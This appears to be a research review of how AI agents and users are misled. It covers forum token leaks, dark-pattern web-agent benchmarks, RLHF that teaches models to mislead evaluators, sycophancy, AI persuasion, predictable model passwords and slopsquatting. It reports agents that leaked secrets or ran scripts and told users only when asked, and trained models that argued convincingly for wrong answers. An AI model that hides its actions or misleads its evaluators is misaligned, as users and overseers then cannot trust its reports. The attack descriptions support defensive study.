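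How agents learn about the forum may also matter. In a further 49 runs described by Head Topics, the instructions didn't mention the forum. Agents opened it in 80% of the runs and signed up in 59%, but only three (about 6%) posted the token and five (about 10%) ran the script, lower rates than in the main test. Agents may assume that their user trusts a forum the user mentions, but 49 runs are too few to be confident that the rates really differ.

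The agents rarely reported what they had done unless asked, so a user who relied on their summaries would have missed most of the breaches. Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave away the token told the user without prompting, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Agents volunteered 15 of the 117 script executions and admitted 109 when asked. The totals of 43 and 117 are larger than 15% and 24% of 181 (about 27 and 43), so they must include runs outside the main test.

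Results differed sharply between models, so the overall figure of 15% depends heavily on which ones the testers included. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every demand in 50 trials, which suggests a true failure rate below about 6% under these conditions. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked tokens. The providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete score. Price is a poor guide to which models leak. TechRadar stresses that cheaper models leaked more, but GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and GPT-6.1-Sol costs $2.

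Security companies have tried more familiar forms of social engineering on agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, reported in June that the security company Varonis had run a phishing test on an agent built with OpenClaw. The article's subtitle calls AI agents "as naive as people". To establish that, researchers would have to send the same messages to people who do the same work with the same access to data and instructions.

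### Web pages designed to mislead

An agent that shops or books travel for its user can encounter manipulation even without an attacker, because it visits pages where businesses use dark patterns designed to manipulate people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer agencies abroad, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined.

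*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) compared how AI agents and people respond to dark patterns on websites. The researchers gave six agents 600 tasks on websites they had generated and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task had a dark pattern that the agent could avoid while still doing what the user wanted. When the researchers removed the patterns from the generated sites, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks. They also recruited 200 people with experience of using the web and didn't tell them about the patterns.

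On the generated sites, the patterns steered the agents in 60% to 79% of attempts and people in 31%. On the real pages, they steered the agents in 55% to 71% of attempts and people in 33%. The paper's headline figure of "over 70%" is the agents' average on the generated sites. Their average on the real pages was 66%.

The table shows how often each kind of pattern worked on the generated sites.

| Kind of pattern | Example | People | Agents, average | Agents, range |
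|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An extra item already in the basket | 55% | 70% | 50–86% |
| Obstruction | A subscription that is hard to cancel | 44% | 94% | 86–100% |
| Forced action | An account that seems compulsory | 34% | 62% | 46–72% |
| Misdirection | A question with a double negative | 23% | 55% | 47–66% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 23% | 69% | 50–88% |
| Social proof | A notice that many people are viewing an item | 18% | 86% | 60–94% |

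There is little sign here that the patterns that work best on people also work best on agents, which we'd expect if agents had simply inherited human weaknesses. Social proof was the least effective pattern on people and the second most effective on agents. The rank correlation between the patterns' effectiveness on people and on agents is only 0.14, although six categories are too few to measure it well. Sneaking, which exploits inattention, came closest to affecting both equally. One agent, OpenAI's o3 running in a program called Browser-Use, fell for it slightly less often than people did.

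The agents' written reasoning shows that they failed in different ways. Some never noticed that a donation had appeared in the basket. Another chose an air fryer advertised as reduced from $1,669.99 to $882.90 over one that cost $882.90 without a discount, because it believed the markdown was real. A third recognized a double negative as a deceptive design, worked through what it meant, and then chose the answer that shared the user's data. The comparison to a hurried shopper explains the first two mistakes fairly well, but the third agent was already suspicious and still got the logic wrong.

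### Are more capable agents easier to mislead?

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more vulnerable. Across four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, the patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% with the smallest model to 73.7% with the largest. When they raised the reasoning limit of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2%, but more reasoning made no difference with o3.

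A page can mislead an agent only if the agent gets far enough through the task. Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents, all using GPT-4o, on TrickyArena, a set of four websites with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on or off. With one pattern switched on, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. But in 66% of its runs, Agent-E avoided the pattern and also failed the task. The researchers watched recordings of 50 such runs from the three weakest agents. In most of them, the agent got stuck in a loop or gave up before the pattern could do any harm.

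Users want an agent that finishes the task without falling for the pattern. All six agents did this in only 13% to 22% of runs, and the difference between Agent-E (22%) and Skyvern (16%) is small. In the tasks they completed, the weaker agents fell for patterns less often (22% for the agent WebArena, 77% for BrowserUse). But WebArena completed far fewer tasks, and probably easier ones.

The same problem affects the results on reasoning. With 256 tokens of reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 16.4% of the tasks and triggered 37.6% of the patterns, so at least 46% of its runs did neither. With 16,384 tokens, that share could be as low as 2%. Even if longer reasoning only helped the agent get further, the patterns' success rate would still have risen. The smallest Qwen model also did neither in at least half of its runs.

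Longer reasoning may also do some harm. In one task, an agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to secure a particular model before it disappeared. With the short reasoning limit, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different product. With the long limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the message might be a clue to a worthwhile product and bought the one it promoted. In humans, by contrast, more thought is supposed to weaken the effect of a shortcut. This is a single example, though, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what caused its choice.

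More capable commercial models weren't more vulnerable. In DECEPTICON, GPT-5 fell for 71% of the patterns on the generated sites and the older GPT-4o for 79%, using the same agent software. The software can matter more than the model. In TrickyArena's comparison of models, GPT-4o had both the highest vulnerability rate, when run with Skyvern, and the lowest, when run with Agent-E. Cuvin and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends mostly on the underlying model, but their agents that used different software also used different models, so their results can't separate the two effects.

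Combining patterns caused failures that couldn't be predicted from the model or from any single pattern. Skyvern avoided a pop-up that tried to shame the user when the pop-up appeared alone, but accepted it when two more patterns were enabled. BrowserUse ignored an advertisement asking for political donations until three other patterns filled the page with overlays. It then clicked "donate now" behind the overlays, where a person couldn't have clicked. It could do so because it was working from the page's code rather than an image of the screen.

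### Why the comparisons with people disagree

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion to DECEPTICON. The researchers used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live shopping, travel and media websites, and wrote 313 tasks that would each normally lead a user past one of the patterns. People avoided the patterns 67.5% of the time and the five agents between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no significant difference between people and agents overall. The 29 human participants found the patterns realistic, and 25 thought the websites had put them there.

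Both benchmarks tested three of the same models. The table shows how often the patterns worked.

| | DECEPTICON, generated sites | DECEPTICON, real pages | SusBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 34.0% or 37.6% |

(Guo and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 in two different agents.)

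People scored about the same in all three columns, while the same models did roughly twice as badly in DECEPTICON, so a difference between the groups of participants can't easily explain the disagreement. The small number of people in SusBench can't easily explain it either. With around 300 tasks per agent, chance could hide a gap of several percentage points between agents and people, but not a gap of 40 points.

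DECEPTICON's method of making tasks may be part of the reason. An agent attempted each generated task, and the system used the results to make the pattern harder to avoid. The researchers ran this step only once to avoid fitting the patterns too closely to the agent. Even so, a pattern adjusted against one agent will probably work better on other agents than on people. This can't be the whole explanation, because the patterns on the real pages didn't go through that process and still steered agents almost as often.

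The tasks seem to matter more. Guo and colleagues tried to make the instructions in SusBench specific enough that an agent wouldn't need to ask a question. A false claim of popularity there might accompany a free trial unrelated to the task, and agents avoided such patterns at least 92% of the time. Some DECEPTICON tasks leave the choice to the agent, such as finding the best air fryer. The seller's claims then bear directly on the decision, and an agent looking for evidence will find them on the page. People given the same loose instructions mostly ignored such claims. So agents may be good at refusing offers unrelated to their task, but much worse than people at discounting what a seller says about a product.

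This explanation is only a hypothesis, since the benchmarks differ in many other ways. Running the same pattern with a loose instruction ("buy the best one") and an exact one ("buy model B") would test it. The agent software also differed, but that alone is unlikely to account for the gap, because Browser Use did well in SusBench with three models but fell for patterns 69% of the time in TrickyArena with GPT-4o.

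The comparison between people and agents also depends on which people are tested. The participants in SusBench had a median age of 25, were well educated and shopped online every week. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which older and less educated people were more susceptible to dark patterns. People in a broader sample would probably do worse, which would make agents look better by comparison.

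None of the three benchmarks tested a model newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so their percentages are for older agents. AE Studio's results with 2026 models show that one model can be far more resistant than another in the same test.

### The same designs for different reasons

In SusBench, people and agents failed on nearly the same designs. Both almost always ignored a large button beside a smaller one, and both usually missed hidden fees and boxes that were already ticked. The rank correlation between people and GPT-5 across the nine pattern types is about 0.8. At first sight, this is good evidence that agents share human weaknesses.

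However, the scoring alone could produce much of this likeness. The browser extension recorded a failure if the user never clicked to reveal a hidden fee or left a pre-ticked box ticked. Anyone who did only the task would fail both tests, but would pass most tests where failing requires clicking on an unwanted offer. A simple program with no psychology could get a similar profile of scores by following its instructions literally.

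Reports and records from people and agents point to different causes. In interviews, participants said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex, often without reading them. One reported closing anything that pops up, even if it might be useful. That habit protects people from attention-grabbing offers but exposes them to trick wording, which they can catch only by reading carefully.

The agents' failures depended more on how they received the page. Browser Use reads the page's code as well as a picture of it, so it could find a close button too faint to see easily. It avoided 93% to 100% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 86% for people and 66% for two agents that saw only the picture. Disguised advertisements reversed the result. Browser Use sometimes marked the button for the model but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. With Gemini or Claude, it avoided fewer than half of these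 advertisements, while the picture-only agents avoided 84% and people avoided 60%.

Ersoy and colleagues found another difference when they changed the appearance and code of a subscription pop-up, for example by replacing the text on its buttons with images of the text. Overall, these changes made BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Skyvern much less able to finish the task, and the agents often fell for the pop-up less too. An agent may stop if it can't tell what a button does, while people often click even when they can't read the small print.

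A research group including Zhiping Zhang and Tianshi Li at Northeastern University reached a similar conclusion by giving people and agents tasks on the same websites. Tran reports in *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online* that both fell for the dark patterns, but apparently for different reasons. Li says that people tend to follow their gut feelings without reading every word, because of how they process information and operate the page. The agents' mistakes included automatically agreeing to terms and conditions or privacy policies.

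This difference matters for testing. Guo and colleagues suggest that designers could use agents in place of people to look for manipulative pages, but caution that agents lack fatigue and emotions. Going by their results, an agent that reads code would miss many pop-ups that catch people and would wrongly flag some disguised advertisements. Assuming that agents share human weaknesses is a more serious mistake for security. A company that did so might leave fake popularity notices out of its tests because most people ignore them, but in DECEPTICON those notices were among the most effective patterns against agents.

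Human supervision didn't solve the problem in the Northeastern study. Participants watched recordings of an agent at work and could pause the video to object. They fell for the dark patterns even more often than when they did the tasks themselves, because they paid attention mainly to the path the agent had chosen. The set-up may exaggerate this, since letting the video run counted as approval and objecting took an extra action. But many real approval systems also make it easier to agree than to object.

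## Experiments on how people respond to AI output

People in the Northeastern study let an agent's mistakes pass. Researchers test how far such lapses depend on the AI's output by giving groups of people different output and comparing what they accept. The results vary with whether the output comes from a model trained with rewards for approval, an assistant that people find convenient, or a model told to persuade. They also depend on what the participants stood to lose and how long a proper check would have taken.

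### Training on hurried judgements

A model rewarded for approval could learn to give correct answers, or to give wrong answers that look correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then had people judge answers from before and after preference training.

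The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to evaluate answers to the questions. Most were teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each evaluator saw a passage, a question, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to choose an answer. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct choice and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. They each had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write their own tests and run the program. They earned up to $9 for a correct verdict.

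In the question task, evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens. That is perhaps 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Evaluators could skim, search for a key phrase or trust the argument, but checking the answer properly was close to impossible.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two sources of reward, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

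| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, although evaluators approved their answers more often. The last column covers only the items that a model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing.

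Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained, so laziness doesn't explain this. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But their usual shortcuts had become less reliable. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself, while afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the student evaluators relied on testing them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easy to find.

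Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models did get better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than this kind of training in general, caused the other models to mislead people.

### A dispute about the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the code behind these results and reports serious problems. The training program cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to settle the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The language model therefore usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to identify it, so training could only reward plausible arguments. The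 original paper mentions neither restriction. Its first author told the critics that human judges in earlier work hadn't had the whole text either.

The critics then retrained a model on the questions with the Chatbot Arena reward, using the full passages, a newer Llama model and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the fall in accuracy must have had another cause as well, perhaps the older model.

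Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the experiment on people. For the programs, they found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped answers at 384 tokens. That cap could itself encourage the dense code the students struggled to read.

The measurement of the evaluators is still valid. People given three minutes approved more wrong answers from a model that training had pushed towards plausibility and couldn't push towards truth. It's much less certain that ordinary preference training produces such a model. The critics accept that the incentive exists, and say it has already led production systems trained on user feedback to mislead people. Even without a bug, training could fail to push a model towards truth when a task is too hard for the raters to judge.

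### How users judge agreeable answers

Users reward agreement too, by rating a model highly or coming back to it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the crowd. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set to be sycophantic or not.

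On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic replies raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.6 to 2.1 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the real ones. They lowered people's willingness to apologize or make amends by 1.0 to 1.3 points in the imagined disputes and by 0.5 in the real ones. Participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher in the two experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

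The imagined disputes are better evidence of an error because there is a crowd verdict to compare with. In the real conflicts nobody knew who was right, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been correct. Checking would have meant asking someone else, perhaps the other person in the quarrel, which is awkward but not difficult. The experiments also compared the two kinds of reply with each other rather than with no advice, and measured what people intended to do.

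Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people approve more of AI that is more sycophantic. They instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and used a fourth without such instructions as a baseline. In one study, 200 people each used one version to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 people got feedback on two practice emails. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. But the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the baseline on any of these measures.

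This fits the results from Cheng and colleagues, whose sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as users want. If so, developers who seek users' approval have a reason to keep sycophancy at its current level, but not much reason to increase it.

The "accuracy–approval gap" in the title is easy to misread because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different conversations. They tested accuracy on factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version scored 81.9%, the version without instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. The human participants talked with the AI about matters of opinion and emails, so they marked down the objective version for its manner. Each study had only about 50 people per version, too few to rule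 out moderate differences in outcomes where it found none, such as the quality of the final emails.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) comes closer to a security setting, because its task had better and worse answers. Novices worked on a complex problem with a chatbot that either endorsed their misconceptions or corrected them. Participants relied on unhelpful advice far more with the sycophantic chatbot, while the correcting one improved their performance. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, which suggests that people don't always prefer a sycophantic chatbot. But 71% didn't notice the sycophancy. Similarly, a developer who knows little about login code may not notice when a model wrongly agrees that his code is safe.

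Sycophancy may also change how people take criticism from others. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had talked to agreeable models became more certain of their views and rated themselves as more intelligent. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which followed a sample of Americans for three weeks. The sycophantic model kept making them feel good in the moment, but they became no more intellectually humble and no closer to the people around them. These conversations were about personal dilemmas, so it is an open question whether a programmer who gets used to a flattering assistant comes to resent a strict colleague.

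### Developers with AI assistants

People may also rely on an assistant because it saves work, even if it doesn't flatter them. In a well-known study, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who used an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security.

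Other trials haven't reproduced the first half of that result. Sandoval and colleagues had students write a shopping-list program in C, and Asare and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, on two C tasks. The table also includes the trial by Mousavi and colleagues and one from *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026).

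| Trial | Participants | Assistant | Effect on security | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47 students and professionals | Codex | Less secure code | Users more likely to overrate their code |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex | At most 10% more critical bugs | |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | More secure on the harder problem only | |
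| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | No significant difference | Many thought insecure code was secure |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers, mostly freelance | Gemini, free or paid | No significant difference | Similar trust in both versions |

In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, each developer did one Java task with Copilot and another without it, and had two hours in total. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. A common mistake there is to accept any certificate, which lets an attacker pose as the server. The other task was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. Copilot helped developers produce working code and slightly reduced some insecure patterns, but it didn't make their use of the security functions significantly safer overall.

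Only two of the 44 explicitly considered security in what they asked Copilot, although all of them knew that the researchers would assess it. When the researchers later tried requests that named the security problem, Copilot fixed some of the mistakes but not all. Almost nobody had taken this easy precaution, which is probably the clearest sign of convenience-seeking in these trials. The misplaced confidence is harder to interpret, because developers can also overrate code they write without help. Blaming the assistant requires comparing how often developers overrate their code with and without it, as Perry and colleagues did.

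Jost and colleagues gave participants two days to build part of a website where users could register, log in and manage a list of links. They checked the code for five common weaknesses, such as poorly stored passwords. Experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and using Gemini didn't make up for a lack of experience. The researchers chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups, so they could have missed a small effect of Gemini, good or bad.

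In both trials the participants earned a fixed fee, AUD 100 in one and $60 in the other, and no real user depended on the code. Careful checking would have taken time and earned them no extra money. But the researchers had told them to attend to security, which an ordinary manager may not do. It's hard to say which matters more. Codex is much older than the assistants in the two 2026 trials, and a weaker model may partly explain why Perry and colleagues found worse code. Together, the trials don't support a general claim that assistants make code less secure.

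Some participants were reluctant to work without AI. Jost and colleagues excluded seven who used it after being told not to, and one person dropped out of the pilot study on learning that they would have to work without it.

An attacker can exploit this reliance if the assistant is compromised. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Sanghak Oh and colleagues in which 30 developers wrote code, some of them with a tool that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code. Those developers were more likely to write insecure code, and the attacker didn't need to deceive them directly. The study was small, but the participants were professionals.

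*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) combined interviews with observed coding sessions for 15 professional engineers and found that, with an AI assistant, they moved from considering security as they wrote code to considering it when they reviewed the result. A developer reviewing a finished login function can overlook the choice of how to store passwords, which they would have had to make if they had written the function themselves. Because the study was small and had no comparison group, it suggests how assistants might change the way developers think about security but doesn't measure that effect.

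### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

In a simulated medical task, Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI aid kept making the same kind of error after the researchers removed the aid. If people had merely been accepting its output, its influence should have ended then, so they seemed to have learned the bias.

Glickman and Sharot studied how people and AI systems influence each other's biases. A model trained on slightly biased human judgements became more biased than the people it had learned from, and people who then worked with the model became more biased themselves. This feedback loop can amplify small human biases.

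Critics point out that the participants in these experiments weren't professionals. Someone who has just learned to classify made-up tissue samples has little besides the aid to rely on, while a radiologist or a security reviewer can check its output against years of experience with other cases. The results are therefore most worrying for people who learn a job while using AI. A junior reviewer trained with a scanner that never flags a certain kind of flaw might not learn to look for that kind of flaw.

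### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that, unlike the systems described so far, were instructed to change people's minds. It compared them with people who persuade in competitions or for a living. Across four experiments, 6,923 people recruited online took part in 18,978 conversations without being told whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

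In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
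|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI stayed about 4 points ahead.

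The people being persuaded had almost nothing at stake, since they were only rating policies on a questionnaire. A fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the canvassers or the model.

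### Shortcuts or more information?

If AI models beat human debaters because they give people more and better reasons, their success isn't evidence that they exploit human shortcuts. Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of the models' advantage to the volume of text they produce. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

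The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were almost no more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

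Participants could hardly have checked. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and the next reply arrived at once.

Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between three explanations. Each extra claim might add a little persuasion. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a shortcut in the sense used here.

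Two findings count somewhat against the idea that the models were more persuasive because they exploited a shortcut. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so a more forceful tone doesn't explain their lead. The models also kept a larger share of their effect over time. After five to ten months, it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so a shortcut should have left the models with the smaller share. But this is weak evidence, because the 95% interval for the models' remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

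Responding to information and using a shortcut may also overlap. Someone who believes a claim because it is specific and sounds researched is responding to its content, but she is still using a shortcut if she can't check it. The small role of accuracy fits this explanation better than the idea that the models had better arguments. A more decisive experiment would keep the number of claims fixed and vary their quality. If weak arguments worked as well as strong ones, people would be responding to the number of claims rather than their quality.

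The format matters a great deal for security. Phishing messages are usually short, and at human length the models lost their advantage over the best people. A criminal may still gain from a model because it costs little and can run continuously, but measuring that gain would require an experiment that compares how often people click on AI-written, human-written and ordinary messages. An agent seeking approval for a code change has no 50-word limit on its description, and a tired reviewer may have no more time per claim than the participants did. However, researchers told the models in these experiments to argue, so the results show how persuasive a model can be, not how often an agent will press a reviewer unasked. The section on incident reports covers a case with a real software maintainer.

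## Measurements of deployed models and how people use them

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue and chose who read the result. Other researchers sample what models write in response to ordinary requests, or study logs of how people use models. This evidence matters to attackers because one model serves millions of people. If it makes the same odd choice for many of them, an attacker can learn that choice by asking it too.

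### Passwords that many users could share

In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. Every answer looked strong, with upper- and lowercase letters, digits and symbols. But 18 of the 50 were the same 16-character string, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, and there were only 30 different passwords in total.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A standard keyboard has 95 printable characters, so one random character has log2(95), or about 6.6 bits. Sixteen random characters have about 105 bits, which means more combinations than anyone can try.

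Attackers don't try passwords in random order, though. They start with the likeliest, so a suitable measure is min-entropy, which depends only on the probability p of the most common password:

min-entropy = −log2(p)

For 16 truly random characters, every password is equally likely and the formula gives the same 105 bits. For Claude's passwords, p is 18/50, or 0.36, and the min-entropy is about 1.5 bits. An attacker's first guess would be right 36% of the time. With only 50 runs, the true share could plausibly be from 24% to 50%, which gives a min-entropy of about 1 to 2 bits.

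Irregular gives a higher figure, 27 bits, because it estimates Shannon entropy, which averages over all possible outcomes. That average can hide a very likely password. Suppose a generator returns one fixed password 36% of the time and 16 random characters otherwise. Its Shannon entropy is about 68 bits, but an attacker who tries the fixed password first will succeed 36% of the time. Irregular also adds up the entropy of each position separately, which overstates how hard the passwords are to guess because the same characters tend to appear together.

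The 36% applies to one model and one wording ("Please generate a password"), at a temperature of 0.7. At the maximum temperature of 1.0, the same string came up in two of ten runs, and at zero it came up in all ten. Other models repeated passwords less often. GPT-5.2's 50 passwords included one exact repeat and Gemini 3 Flash's included none, but both lists had strong patterns. For example, 44 of GPT-5.2's passwords began with a lowercase "v". Irregular used the probabilities that GPT-5.2 assigned to each character to estimate that one of its 20-character passwords had about 20 bits of entropy, so guessing it would take about a million tries.

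### A human bias or likely text?

Claude's passwords do look human in one way, because none contained the same character twice. About three quarters of random 16-character strings would contain a repeat. People also tend to avoid repeats when they try to invent random sequences, and Irregular suggests that Claude avoided them because repetition looks less random.

The repetition of whole passwords has a simpler explanation. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to likely text, but a password generator needs every string to be equally unlikely. People choose predictable passwords, such as names, dates and "123456", mostly because they have to remember them. Nobody would choose `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` because it was easy to remember. The closest human comparison is probably one person who invents a "random" password, forgets having done so and is asked for another. That person might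 be just as repetitive, but an attacker couldn't do much with one person's habit, whereas a model's habit affects everyone who sends it a similar request.

Preference training after pretraining may also narrow the choice, because it can turn a small preference for one strong-looking string into a large one. Comparing pretrained models with their tuned versions would test this, but Irregular didn't do so.

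Coding agents create passwords while setting up databases and other services, so users may never see them. Some agents wrote the password themselves instead of running a standard command that produces random characters. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran the command when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but not when the request said "suggest". Irregular also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for fragments typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of matches, including test code and setup instructions. The matches show that people publish such passwords, but not that the passwords protect anything valuable, and Irregular reports no break-in that used one.

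An attacker would also have to guess which model the victim used and roughly what the victim asked. If both guesses are right, the usual limit on failed logins may not help, because the attacker could try a very common password in the first few attempts.

### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers build on packages, pieces of software that other people have published. Python programmers get most of theirs from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A single command downloads and installs a package by name. Models that write code sometimes name a package that nobody has published.

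Anyone with an email address can publish a package under a name that a model has invented. An attacker asks models many programming questions, notes which invented names recur, and uploads malicious packages under those names. Later, a developer asks a similar question, gets one of those names and runs the install command. The command would normally fail and reveal the mistake, but the attacker's package lets it succeed, and the malicious code can run on the developer's computer. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

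*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) is the main study of AI models recommending software packages that do not exist. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released in 2023 and 2024, and found 205,474 different invented package names. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the packages recommended across all the models did not exist.

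Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions and checked every name against the live registries. The table compares his results with the earlier ones.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 open models, average | 21.7% | – |
| 2023–24 commercial models, average | 5.2% | – |
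| GPT-4 Turbo, best of the earlier models | 3.6% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
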